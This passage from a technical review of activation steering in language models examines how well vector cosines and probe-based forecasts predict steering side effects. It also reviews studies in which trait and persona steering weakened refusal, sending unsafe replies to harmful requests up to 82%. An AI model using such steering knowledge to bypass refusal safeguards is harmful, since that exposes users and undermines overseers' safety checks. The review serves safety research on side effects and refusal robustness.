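The raw cosine explains at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best variant explains 23%. On Qwen the cosine is somewhat informative, since an $R^2$ of 0.19 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. Removing the shared component eliminates most of that signal on Qwen, but on Gemma 3 12B the cosine is nearly useless until the component is removed. Operators cannot tell which case applies without measuring the side effects. Whitening is the most consistent option, but its signal depends almost entirely on the shared component. The cosine was no better at predicting changes in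 refusal, which operators worry about most.

The cosine may predict poorly partly because behaviours differ in sensitivity, which it cannot represent. Correcting for this did not help. On a self-normalised version of the matrix, which appears to scale the effects by each vector's effect on its own behaviour, the held-out $R^2$ was slightly below zero in all three models. This result is hard to interpret, though, because dividing by a small effect adds noise.

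The cosine predicted side effects better when the researchers looked only at the significant ones. The raw cosine explained 30% of their variance on Qwen, and the cosine with the shared component removed explained 35% on Gemma 3 12B. On Gemma 3 4B, the figure was still only 15%. The researchers added this analysis after settling on their main one.

In a smaller experiment on Gemma 3 4B, the researchers steered each of 26 behaviours at its own layer. The raw cosine had no predictive value ($R^2$ of −0.022), although they estimate that they would probably have detected a true $R^2$ of 0.04. Significant side effects appeared at every level of cosine. The experiment also used fewer prompts, shorter replies and the same dose setting for every vector, so the change of layer may not fully explain the result. Still, the result suggests that the cosine is even less useful when vectors enter at different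 layers.

### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

The forecast replaces the two unknown parts of $r_j^\top J v_i$ with estimates from ordinary text. The researchers collected between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered replies per model, scored them with the judge, and recorded the activations at the injection layer and a later readout layer. From this they fitted two things by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights:

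1. For each behaviour $j$, a probe $r_j$ that predicts the judge's score from the readout-layer activation.
2. For the whole model, a matrix $W$ that predicts the readout-layer activation from the injection-layer activation.

The forecast for steering behaviour $i$ is then

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = \langle W v_i, r_j \rangle.$$

Swapping $i$ and $j$ gives a different number, so the forecast can have opposite signs for the two orders. It also works for behaviours that have a probe but no working steering vector.

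A map fitted to ordinary text can be informative about steering because, under ideal conditions, it equals the average of the Jacobian $J$ over that text. By Stein's lemma, this would hold for $W$ if activations at the injection layer were normally distributed, the readout activation depended only on them, and the fit had no penalty. Real activations are not normally distributed, and the readout activation also depends on earlier tokens, so $W$ mixes the true response with correlations in the text.

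In the two-dimensional example, the regression can recover the coupling of 0.8 if the first coordinate varies in ordinary text. If it hardly varies, the data contain almost no information about the coupling, and the penalty pushes the estimate toward zero. A steering vector along a direction that varies little in ordinary text would therefore seem harmless, even if it had side effects.

### Accuracy on new behaviours

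For each steering vector, the researchers ranked the other behaviours by predicted side effect and compared this ranking with the measured one using Spearman's rank correlation. The "new source" column below gives the result for each model. For the "new target" column, they instead held out a measured behaviour and ranked the steering vectors by their effect on it. They included only behaviours that the probes detected reliably in unsteered text, which left 42, 37 and 46 targets.

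| Method | Gemma 3 4B, new source | Gemma 3 4B, new target | Gemma 3 12B, new source | Gemma 3 12B, new target | Qwen2.5-7B, new source | Qwen2.5-7B, new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.145 | 0.197 | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.282 | 0.229 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.244 | 0.275 | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.248 | 0.208 |
| Direct probe, $\langle v_i, r_j \rangle$ | 0.288 | 0.223 | 0.338 | 0.290 | 0.248 | 0.240 |
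| Forecast, $\langle W v_i, r_j \rangle$ | 0.354 | 0.269 | 0.393 | 0.341 | 0.352 | 0.365 |
| Reliability ceiling | 0.827 | 0.794 | 0.890 | 0.865 | 0.907 | 0.888 |

The ceiling estimates the highest correlation that even a perfect forecast could reach, given the noise in the measured side effects.

The forecast did better than the raw cosine in all six comparisons, significantly so in five. It did significantly better than the whitened cosine in four, and about equally well on new targets in the Gemma models. Part of the advantage over the whitened cosine depends on tuning the penalty for $W$. With a fixed penalty, the advantage on new sources in the Gemma models was no longer significant.

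The whitened cosine beat the forecast on Gemma 3 12B at every threshold for how reliable a probe had to be for its behaviour to count. This seems inconsistent with the main comparison, where the forecast scored 0.393 against the whitened cosine's 0.274, unless the threshold sweep used a different version of $W$. On all 67 behaviours, the forecast scored 0.221, 0.299 and 0.267 on new sources, and the direct probe was slightly better on Gemma 3 12B.

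These rank correlations are not comparable with the $R^2$ values above, because the $R^2$ covers all pairs of validated behaviours, while the rank correlation is computed from the order within one row or column. A correlation of 0.35 squares to only 0.12, which is less than the 0.19 that the raw cosine explains on Qwen. Only the rank correlations compare the two methods on the same scale, and by that measure the forecast is better but still far below the ceiling.

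For comparison, *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports a rank correlation of about 0.33 for predictions of a different effect, spillover between traits after fine-tuning. The predictions came from a language model's summary of how personality traits correlate in people and used no activations.

The cosine is more useful for finding an already measured vector with similar side effects. For each new vector, the researchers found the most similar measured vector by cosine and copied its list of side effects. This gave rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.52 on new sources, well above the forecast's. Copying works better because, to first order, the effects of steering $i$ are $g_1 \cdot v_i$, $g_2 \cdot v_i$ and so on, so two nearly identical vectors have nearly identical effects whatever the gradients are. Using the cosine between $v_i$ and $v_j$ to predict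 the effect of $i$ on $j$ needs the much stronger assumption that $g_j$ points along $v_j$. However, copying requires a side-effect matrix to have been measured for that model first.

### The largest side effects

An operator usually wants to know which behaviours to test before deployment, and the forecast is less useful for this than its average correlation suggests. On average, only 1.3 to 1.7 of the five behaviours with the strongest predictions had measured effects in the largest 10%. Ranking behaviours by how much they usually move, regardless of what the operator steers, found 2.1 to 2.7 out of five, but this ranking requires measured side effects from other vectors.

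The forecast is more useful for predicting the sign of a side effect. Among the 10% of pairs with the strongest predictions, it got the sign right for 68%, 78% and 71% on the three models, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. But the raw cosine was right for 66%, 75% and 67% of its own strongest predictions. On matched pairs, the forecast beat the cosine by 1.4, 2.3 and 4.1 percentage points, with confidence intervals that all include zero. On the subset of pairs whose measured effects were also among the largest, the cosine was right 95%, 89% and 94% of the time and the forecast 90%, 97% and 91%.

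When the cosine between two vectors is unusually large, whether positive or negative, its sign predicts the side effect about as well as the forecast's sign does. The forecast covers more pairs, since 19 to 28% of those it flagged involved a behaviour without a validated vector, for which no cosine exists. Both methods miss most of the largest effects, and at this cut-off the forecast caught only 18 to 23% of them.

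### Errors in the probes

The forecast can fail because $W$ mispredicts how the vector changes on its way through the layers, or because the probes misidentify the behaviours. To separate the two, the researchers steered the model, measured the true change in the readout-layer activation and applied the same probes to it. The rank correlations on new sources were 0.327, 0.447 and 0.343. A perfect $W$ would therefore have improved the forecast on Gemma 3 12B and made almost no difference on the other two models.

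They then refitted the probes on the steering vectors' activation changes and side effects instead of the judge's scores on ordinary text. Each new probe learned from all the vectors except one and predicted the effect of the one left out. The rank correlations for the three models rose to 0.652, 0.676 and 0.700. With the vectors' labels shuffled, the correlations were only 0.156 to 0.227, so the new probes had learned more than which behaviours usually change.

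Most of the shortfall thus comes from the probes. A direction that detects empathy in ordinary replies apparently predicts poorly which steering vectors make replies more empathetic. One reason may be that steering pushes activations outside the probes' training range. The refitted probes are impractical as a replacement because fitting them requires measurements from steering with dozens of vectors. They may also succeed partly because of the main pattern in the matrix, since a probe that learned only whether a vector makes replies more elaborate would rank many side effects correctly.

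The original probes learn to imitate the judge's scores, and the side effects are measured with those same scores, so any systematic confusion in the judge could make the forecast look better than it is. This effect is probably small, because the judge's confusions on unsteered text did not predict the matrix of side effects.

### Linear distortion or nonlinearity

The cosine could fail because later layers act on the vector linearly but change its direction, because the model reads a behaviour along a different direction from the one that writes it, or because the layers are nonlinear. The forecast accounts for the first two and ignores the third. It still works, and on two of the three models it does about as well as the measured change in activations, which suggests that nonlinearity between the two layers is not the main cause. The probes limit this evidence, because with a poor probe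 a good map and a perfect one would score similarly. Refitting the probes with $W v_i$ in place of the measured change would be a sharper test.

Which of the two linear causes matters more depends on the model. On new sources in the Gemma models, replacing $v_j$ with the probe $r_j$ accounts for more than two thirds of the improvement over the raw cosine, and $W$ adds the rest. On Qwen, the probe alone does worse than the raw cosine, and the whole improvement comes from $W$.

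The map $W$ may help partly by filtering out irrelevant parts of the vector. To test this, the researchers kept only the component of $v_i$ in the directions along which ordinary activations vary most (between 33 and 100 directions, depending on the model) and compared it directly with the probe. On Gemma 3 12B this filter scored 0.377, close to the full map's 0.393. On Qwen it scored 0.213 against the map's 0.352, so there the map must do something more, probably turning the vector toward the directions that later layers use.

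*Steering Awareness* (2025), a study of whether a model can detect that it is being steered, gives more direct evidence that later layers change a steering vector's direction. The researchers used 140 concepts to fit a matrix plus a constant vector that predicts the change at layer 41 from the injected vector. For concepts outside the training set, the predicted change had a cosine of 0.85 with the real one. Using a rescaled copy of the injected vector as the prediction gave 0.44, which would be close to 1 if the layers in between mostly passed the vector through unchanged.

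The constant vector alone had a cosine of 0.31 with the real change. This constant part is a sign of nonlinearity, because a linear map produces zero change from a zero vector. With the anger vector, the change at layer 41 promoted words such as "Yes" and "detect", so the shared response may be specific to a model that reports on its own steering.

Ong and colleagues also tested whether scores rise linearly with the dose. For significant side effects, the data departed from a straight line on 12%, 20% and 23% of prompts in the three models, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Adding a quadratic term raised the $R^2$ by a median of 0.06 to 0.075. With 20 replies per prompt, even a useless term would typically add 0.02 or 0.03, so these increases overstate the real curvature. The curvature is largest on Qwen, which received the strongest steering relative to its activations. At a dose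 of half the activation's length, normalisation alone would weaken every orthogonal reading by about 11%, as in the earlier example.

So at doses that keep the text coherent, curvature is real but small. This test could have missed three kinds of nonlinearity. The first is nonlinearity at strong doses, which the researchers excluded by design. The second is interaction between two vectors, which steering with one vector at a time cannot reveal. The third is spillover that depends on the prompt, such as an effect that appears only when the user has stated an opinion. The researchers looked for differences between the six contexts, but after they subtracted the average effect for each pair, the remaining effects in two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.28 on Gemma 3 4B. Real differences between contexts could still exist, but 16 prompts per context are too few to measure them well.

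For single vectors at moderate doses, the cosine most likely fails because $v_j$ is a poor substitute for $J^\top r_j$, even when the response to steering is nearly linear. A better linear measure should therefore predict much of the spillover that the cosine misses, but finding one without steered data has proved difficult.

### Related evidence from other groups

No replication or published critique of the study seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, cite it as one reason to evaluate a vector's intended effect and its side effects separately, but do not test its results.

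*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026), the closest independent work, appeared two months earlier. It starts from the same first-order argument but studies sparse autoencoder features instead of behaviours. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models, from Pythia-70M to Llama 3.1 8B, and counted how many features in a later layer changed. Statistics computed before steering predicted how cleanly a feature would steer, and did so better than the frequency or strength of its activation. The best predictor differed between models. In GPT-2 small, it was how much the feature's direction overlaps with those of other features. In Pythia, the best predictor of the number of later features affected was how strongly the direction acts on the logits.

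Overlap therefore seems to help predict something coarser, the total spillover a vector will cause. Ong and colleagues similarly found that a summary of each vector's raw cosines ranked the vectors by their total side effects with correlations of 0.51, 0.84 and 0.34 on the three models, while the length of $W v_i$ gave 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65. Some of this correlation reflects dose, because the researchers used smaller doses for vectors that disrupted the text more. After they controlled for dose, the correlations for the length of $W v_i$ fell to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56.

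In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (September 2026) argue that overlap plays a larger role in spillover. They steered answers to questions about climate policy toward four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and the interests of future generations. On Llama 3.1 8B, difference-of-means vectors for these values had cosines of 0.70 to 0.85. They added the vectors with coefficients $G^{-1}w$ instead of $w$, where $G$ is the matrix of cosines and $w$ lists how much emphasis the operator wants on each value. When the operator wants to raise only one value, the added vector is exactly orthogonal to the raw directions of the other three. This is a cleaner test of whether overlap causes spillover than the symmetric method in the personality experiments, which only made the new vectors orthogonal to each other.

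Judges compared each steered reply with an unsteered one and chose the reply that emphasised a given value more. On Llama 3.2 3B, the correction raised how often they chose the steered reply for the target value from 55.2% to 56.8%, and lowered the average for the other three values from 49.4% to 42.9%. The gap between target and other values, which the paper calls the net steering effect, grew from 5.9 to 14.0 points. The correction also increased the gap for two other ways of extracting the vectors, though by less.

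The result shows that changing the overlap can change the side effects, but it does not support the paper's claim that the cosines predict them. Before the correction, 49.4% of choices favoured the steered reply on the other values, which is no spillover if 50% means no change. Cosines near 0.8 would have predicted a clear increase. The correction worked by pushing the other values below their unsteered level. It may also have strengthened the steering, because the corrected vector is longer (about twice as long for four directions with cosines of 0.8) unless the researchers rescaled it.

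Pan and colleagues also fitted probes for each value, and these had cosines of only 0.01 to 0.09 with the difference-of-means vectors. They infer that the directions that detect a value are not the ones that steer it, which fits the trouble Ong and colleagues had with probes. But they go too far in calling the probe directions "causally inert", because steering with the probes on Llama 3.2 3B produced a net effect of 5.8 points, almost the same as with the uncorrected vectors.

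## Trait steering and refusal: does overlap predict the effect?

Operators often check whether a new steering vector might affect a model's refusal of harmful requests. They compute a refusal direction, usually the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and take its cosine with the new vector. A negative cosine is a sign that steering may weaken refusal. Ong and colleagues cite several studies, including *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026), in which steering toward harmless goals, such as general compliance or an output style, weakened refusal. Researchers disagree about whether the cosine predicts which vectors will have this effect.

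### Nine vectors in six models

The strongest case for the cosine as a predictor comes from Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5 toward nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness, short-sightedness about rewards and anti-LGBTQ views. None of the nine is about refusal. They computed each vector from multiple-choice questions, subtracting the mean activation at answers that don't show the behaviour from the mean activation at answers that do.

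A judge model decided how many of 100 harmful requests received an unsafe reply. The researchers put each request to the model plainly and in two adversarial wordings from earlier work. For each vector, they subtracted the unsafe rate at a dose of −1.5 from the rate at 1.5 and divided by 3, the width of the dose range. They then fitted a line for each model:

$$\text{slope of unsafe rate} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \cos(v, \hat{r}),$$

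where $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction. If overlap matters, $\gamma_1$ should be negative, because a vector that points along refusal should lower the unsafe rate. The table gives $\gamma_1$ in percentage points per unit of dose, with $R^2$ in brackets.

| Model | Plain requests | First adversarial wording | Second adversarial wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | −22 (0.66) | 1 (0.02) | −32 (0.88) |
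| Llama 2 7B | −18 (0.90) | −37 (0.87) | −54 (0.94) |
| Gemma 7B | −52 (0.85) | −82 (0.87) | −39 (0.64) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −27 (0.92) | −125 (0.85) | −66 (0.88) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −20 (0.61) | −181 (0.91) | −154 (0.98) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −29 (0.84) | −193 (0.88) | −242 (0.91) |

On Qwen2.5 32B with the first adversarial wording, lowering a vector's cosine by 0.1 adds about 19 points to the unsafe rate per unit of dose. The cosine failed to predict the effect only on Qwen2.5 3B, because steering moved the unsafe rate by an average of just 1.4 points, which left almost nothing to predict.

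The cosine also correctly predicted the effect of steering where a behaviour's name would mislead. Steering toward coordination with other AI systems made the models safer, and that vector has a positive cosine with refusal. On the Qwen models, refusals of harmless requests rose sharply under the anti-LGBTQ vector, which has a positive cosine with refusal, and fell under a self-awareness vector, which has a negative one.

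Each fit uses very few vectors. The paper does not state the number of points per regression, but its p-value of 0.696 for a correlation of 0.15 matches nine points. With nine points, the 95% interval for a correlation of −0.93 runs from about −0.70 to −0.99, which is still a strong relationship. However, the fits are in-sample, and all six models use the same nine behaviours. Li, Fastowski and colleagues also describe the cosines as bimodal, with one group of vectors opposing refusal and another supporting it. A line through two clusters can have a high $R^2$ even if the cosine predicts little about the order within each cluster.

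$\gamma_1$ grows with model size in the Qwen family, which has been interpreted as evidence that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. Longer trait vectors in the larger models could also explain the growth. The dose multiplies an unscaled difference of means, so a longer vector produces a steeper slope at the same cosine.

### What remains after removing the overlap

Li, Fastowski and colleagues then subtracted from each steering vector its component along $\hat{r}$, which sets the cosine to zero. This shrank the average change in the unsafe rate by 11% on Qwen2.5 3B, 15% on Gemma, 25% on Llama and 19 to 20% on the three larger Qwen models. The change should have disappeared if that component caused it.

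The paper reasonably presents this as causal evidence that the refusal component accounts for part of the effect, but at least three quarters of the effect remained. Some of the remainder is probably noise, because an average of absolute changes counts random fluctuations as effects, and each setting had only one run of 100 requests. Noise is unlikely to explain most of the remainder on Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, where the average change under adversarial wordings was still 10 to 17 points.

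The first-order formula shows how a cosine can predict an effect that it mostly does not cause. Write the steering vector as $v = c\,\hat{r} + u$, with $u$ orthogonal to $\hat{r}$, and let $g$ be the gradient of refusal at the injection layer. The effect on refusal is

$$g \cdot v = c\,(g \cdot \hat{r}) + g \cdot u.$$

The subtraction removes the first term and leaves $g \cdot u$. Because $c$ predicts the total so well even though $g \cdot u$ makes up most of it, $g \cdot u$ must vary with $c$ across the nine vectors, so vectors that overlap the refusal direction also overlap other directions that affect refusal. That is plausible for nine vectors extracted in the same way from similar questions, but it need not hold for a vector from another source. It fails once an operator has orthogonalised a vector against the refusal direction, because the cosine then predicts no change but most of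 the change remains.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest that refusal may occupy several directions, or that later layers may rebuild the component they removed. The first suggestion has good support. Wollschläger and colleagues found, in every model they tested, regions of activation space spanned by up to five orthogonal directions, all of which control refusal. The cosine between a trait direction and one of these directions does not measure the trait direction's overlap with the others.

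### Big Five vectors on Llama 3.1 8B

*Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to personality. The researchers extracted a unit-length vector for each Big Five trait from 200 pairs of contrasting sentences and added it to Llama 3.1 8B at each of layers 8 to 15, with a dose of 1. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, then labelled the model's replies to about 380 harmful requests. Without steering, about 4% of the replies were unsafe.

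The cosines below are averages of their layer-by-layer values over the eight steered layers.

| Trait | Cosine with refusal | Unsafe rate, steered toward the trait | Unsafe rate, steered away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.12 | 81% | 41% |
| Conscientiousness | −0.17 | 77% | 30% |
| Extraversion | −0.06 | 48% | 63% |
| Agreeableness | −0.16 | 72% | 45% |
| Neuroticism | 0.07 | 9% | 63% |

The cosine predicts the gap between the two steered columns well, with a correlation of −0.96 across the five traits. Only extraversion, which has the smallest cosine, has the wrong sign. Li, Fastowski and colleagues regressed essentially the same gap on the cosine, so the two studies agree. The trait's name would again have misled an operator, because a system prompt describing a conscientious person gave an unsafe rate of 5%, while the conscientiousness vector gave 77%.

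However, the cosine does not predict whether steering makes the model less safe, which is what an operator needs to know. All ten unsafe rates under steering are above the 4% baseline. Steering away from conscientiousness moves the activations toward refusal, so it should have made the model safer, but the unsafe rate rose to 30%.

A cosine cannot predict this kind of change, because the change has the same direction for $v$ and $-v$ while their cosines have opposite signs. For every trait in the table, the rise common to both poles is larger than the part that reverses with the sign of the dose. Dilution by normalisation does not depend on that sign, so it could produce such a rise if it weakens the reading that triggers refusal. The paper reports no control with random vectors, so the cause could also be a general disturbance of the model.

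These results also show that a cosine as small as −0.17 can accompany an unsafe rate of 77%. By the 0.5 threshold that Bhandari and colleagues used to decide which personality vectors to orthogonalise, all five of these vectors would have counted as nearly independent of refusal.

### Combined traits

For a persona with several traits, Li, Yang and colleagues add the trait vectors. The dot product of the sum with the refusal direction is the sum of the individual cosines, with the sign reversed for each trait steered downward, so the linear account can also be applied to combinations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between its prediction and the unsafe rate is −0.76 across the ten single-trait conditions in the table, but −0.06 across the thirteen distinct combinations in the study.

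Two personas with exactly opposite steering vectors both had high unsafe rates. High conscientiousness with high agreeableness gave 82%, the highest of any persona on the model, and low conscientiousness with low agreeableness gave 73%. The researchers inspected replies from the first persona and found them coherent and on topic, so its score can't be explained by garbled text that the classifier wrongly flagged.

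Combining traits had even less predictable effects on Qwen3.5-9B. The five trait–refusal cosines have the same signs as on Llama, and steering toward or away from any single trait gave an unsafe rate of 2.5 to 8%, compared with 2.8% under a neutral system prompt.

| Persona on Qwen3.5-9B | Unsafe rates of its traits steered alone | Unsafe rate when combined |
|---|---|---|
| High conscientiousness, high agreeableness | 3.5%, 8.0% | 23.5% |
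| Low conscientiousness, low agreeableness | 7.5%, 5.0% | 25.0% |
| High conscientiousness, high extraversion, low agreeableness | 3.5%, 2.8%, 5.0% | 44.5% |

The additivity test gives an interaction of about 15 points for the first persona. The length of the combined vector does not explain the pattern. Based on the study's average cosines between traits, the third persona's vector is about 1.4 times as long as a single-trait vector and the first's is about 1.8 times as long, yet the third had nearly twice the unsafe rate. Li, Yang and colleagues accept that their linear account misses these nonlinearities and present it as specific to Llama. They still recommend using the cosine to screen vectors on a given model, which seems reasonable for single traits at most.

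They also report that steering hardly changed safety on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5-27B, whichever persona they used, and infer that these models resist such perturbations. At least for Gemma, the dose may instead have been too small. Kelkar and colleagues needed a dose of 2,000 with length-one vectors on Gemma 2 27B, whereas this study used a dose of 1 at each of eight layers.

### Twenty-six behaviours on Gemma 3 4B

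Ong and colleagues tested the refusal check on 26 of their behaviours in Gemma 3 4B. Across these behaviours, they computed the correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its effect on refusal. Because they measured refusal rather than unsafe replies, the correlation should be strongly positive if the check works.

Ong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.01 in a control experiment that steered each behaviour at its own layer, 0.24 when they used directions from a common injection layer, and 0.05 for a pooled version of the matrix. These three analyses cover the same 26 behaviours in one model, so they count as a single test. With 26 points, the 95% interval for the largest correlation, 0.24, is about −0.16 to 0.57. This range includes a moderate relationship but excludes anything like the 0.9 that Li, Fastowski and colleagues found. Ong and colleagues conclude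 that a low cosine with a safety direction is no evidence that steering is safe.

The full cross-effect matrices suggest that refusal is connected to other behaviours differently in each model family. The trade-off between elaborate and terse replies accounts for 41 to 43% of the squared size of the significant side effects on four core safety behaviours in the Gemma models, and 60% in Qwen2.5-7B. A vector's effect on how much the model elaborates may therefore predict its effect on refusal better in Qwen than in Gemma.

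### Why the studies disagree

| | Li, Fastowski and colleagues | Li, Yang and colleagues | Ong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 9 per model | 5 traits, alone and combined | 26 |
| Models with refusal cosines tested | 6 | Mainly Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
| Prompts | 100 harmful requests, in three wordings | About 380 harmful requests | Six contexts, one with borderline-harmful requests |
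| Outcome | Change in unsafe rate from negative to positive dose | Unsafe rate at a fixed dose | Change in a judge's refusal score with dose |
| Steering layer | One per model | Eight at once | Each behaviour's own layer in a control; one common layer in the main matrices |
| Correlation with the cosine | −0.78 to −0.99 in 17 of 18 fits | −0.96 for the gap between poles, −0.06 for combinations | 0.01, 0.24 and 0.05 |

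The prompts probably account for much of the conflict. A request to book a flight gives a model nothing to refuse, so its refusal score stays near the bottom of the scale whichever vector is applied. Averaging over such prompts shrinks the differences between vectors that the cosine is supposed to predict. But small effects alone are not enough to hide the relationship. In Li, Fastowski and colleagues' experiments, steering usually changed the unsafe rate on plain harmful requests by less than 15 points, and the cosine still explained 61 to 92% of the variance.

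The studies also used different vectors. The nine in the first study fall into two groups on either side of refusal, while most of the 26 in the third describe an assistant's working habits, which may have little to do with refusal in either direction. Across all of Ong and colleagues' behaviours, unusually large cosines tended to have the right sign. Both sets of results would fit if the cosine separates vectors that clearly weaken refusal from those that clearly strengthen it, but fails to rank the vectors in between.

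The range of cosines probably doesn't explain why prediction sometimes fails, because the overlaps are small even where prediction works. An unsafe rate can change by at most 100 percentage points over a dose range of 3, so the slopes in the first study lie between −33 and 33. With slopes in that range, the coefficient of −193 on Qwen2.5 32B implies that the nine cosines had a standard deviation of at most 0.16.

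The choice of layer could also matter. The correlation in Ong and colleagues' data was highest when the directions came from the same layer, but a rise from 0.01 to 0.24 is within the noise for 26 points. Steering the model with their 26 vectors on the 100 harmful requests, with random vectors as a control and the unsteered model as the baseline, would distinguish between most of these explanations.

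### Representational independence

Wollschläger and colleagues had already tested something close to the suggestion that later layers rebuild a missing refusal component. They started with $v$, the difference-of-means refusal direction, and trained a second direction $r$ that also controls refusal but is exactly orthogonal to $v$, so removing an activation's component along $v$ doesn't change its component along $r$ at that layer.

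They ran 128 harmful instructions through the model, first normally and then with the component along $v$ removed. At every layer, they recorded the cosine between $r$ and the activation at the last token. Then they swapped the roles of the two directions, removing $r$ and recording the cosine with $v$. In both cases, removing one direction lowered the other's cosine with the activation in the later layers, even though the two directions were exactly orthogonal.

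Changes in the activation's length cannot explain this result. Removing a component shortens the activation, which raises its cosine with every orthogonal direction by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1 - c^2}$, where $c$ is the cosine between the activation and the removed direction. For $c = 0.3$, the cosine would rise by about 5%, but the researchers observed a fall.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer $l$ in the set,

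$$\cos(x^{(l)}, \lambda) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-\mu}, \lambda) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(x^{(l)}, \mu) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-\lambda}, \mu).$$

Here $x^{(l)}_{-\mu}$ is the activation at layer $l$ when the researcher removes $\mu$ at that layer and every earlier one. The condition compares activations after the layers have acted, so it covers any way one direction could affect the other, linear or nonlinear.

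Wollschläger and colleagues found a direction with this kind of independence by adding the squared differences between the two sides to the training objective. The direction still controls refusal but hardly affects, or responds to, the difference-of-means direction. They repeated the procedure and found several such directions, each trained to be independent of all the earlier ones.

Applying the condition to trait steering would take some care. The condition concerns removing a direction, while steering adds one, and the effects can differ at doses large enough for the layers to respond nonlinearly. It also measures how strongly a direction is present in the activations, and Ong and colleagues found with probes that a direction that detects a behaviour in ordinary text can be a poor guide to how steering changes that behaviour. Exact equality is too strict in practice, because the length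 effect alone breaks it slightly even when the later layers do nothing. Checking the condition also requires running the model with the intervention. This takes far less compute than generating and judging steered replies, but the cosine's main advantage is that it needs only the two vectors.

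## Similarity measures that include the downstream computation

Comparing angles in a geometry derived from the model's own computation takes less work than testing for representational independence. An inner product defines lengths and angles in a space. Any symmetric matrix $M$ with positive eigenvalues gives an inner product, $a^\top M b$, which can weight some directions more heavily than others. The ordinary dot product is the case where $M$ is the identity. The proposals below differ in how they choose $M$.

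### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from the model's last step, which scores each possible next token $y$ by the dot product of the final residual-stream vector $\lambda$ and the token's unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$. They define a concept by pairs of tokens that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. For example, gender and language are causally separable because English and French each have words for both a king and a queen.

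Each concept has a read direction and a write direction. The read direction $\gamma_W$ is the difference between the unembedding vectors in a pair, because its dot product with $\lambda$ gives the log-odds of "queen" over "king". The write direction $\lambda_W$ raises the probability of the female word when added to $\lambda$, without affecting any causally separable concept $Z$. This requires $\lambda_W \cdot \gamma_Z = 0$.

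Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if it makes the read directions of causally separable concepts orthogonal. They prove that, when there are enough separable concepts to span the space, such an inner product also converts each read direction into the matching write direction. It therefore supplies what the cosine test lacks, a known relation between reading and writing. Their concrete choice uses the covariance $\Sigma$ of the unembedding vectors:

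$$\langle \gamma_W, \gamma_Z \rangle_C = \gamma_W^\top \Sigma^{-1} \gamma_Z.$$

Whitening the unembedding vectors (multiplying each by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$) and taking ordinary dot products gives the same number. The write direction is $\lambda_W = \Sigma^{-1}\gamma_W$.

Suppose a two-dimensional model has four words, with "king" at $(-2,-1)$, "queen" at $(0,-1)$, "roi" at $(0,1)$ and "reine" at $(2,1)$. Changing gender adds $(2,0)$ in either language, and changing language adds $(2,2)$ for either gender. The cosine between these read directions is 0.71. But

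$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 2\end{pmatrix},$$

and the causal inner product of $(2,0)$ and $(2,2)$ is 0. The write direction for gender is proportional to $(1,-1)$. Adding $(1,-1)$ to $\lambda$ raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 2 and leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged, whereas adding $(1,0)$ raises both by 2.

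The covariance gives the right answer here because gender and language vary independently across the four words. Whether it also does in a real vocabulary has to be tested. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that Park's group found features such as gender, English-to-French translation and the country-to-capital link to be orthogonal under this inner product when they were causally separable.

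Character traits fit the definition poorly. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that a concept like truthfulness does not correspond to particular pairs of tokens, and the same is true of sycophancy. The theory also covers only the final layer, where the dot product with $\gamma(y)$ applies, but Lee and colleagues note that linear interventions tend to work best at intermediate layers. Ong and colleagues whitened the cosine with the covariance of activations at the injection layer, so this derivation does not support their version, which had only modest success.

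### The objection from random concepts

Golechha and Nandi argue in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* (2024) that this kind of orthogonality appears "practically everywhere", including where it should not. They tested a follow-up by Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which extends the method to categories without a natural opposite, such as "animal". Golechha and Nandi ran its code on Gemma 2B with two new sets of categories. In one set, words for joy were spread around zero on the sadness axis, although opposites would be expected to score negative. The other set had five categories of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and these were also nearly orthogonal. Concepts computed from a random, untrained unembedding matrix were nearly orthogonal as well.

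*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a longer version written with Bushnaq, explains why most concepts come out nearly orthogonal after whitening. If a vocabulary had no more words than the model has dimensions, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly orthogonal, whatever the words meant. Real vocabularies are much larger, but in so many dimensions even random directions are nearly orthogonal.

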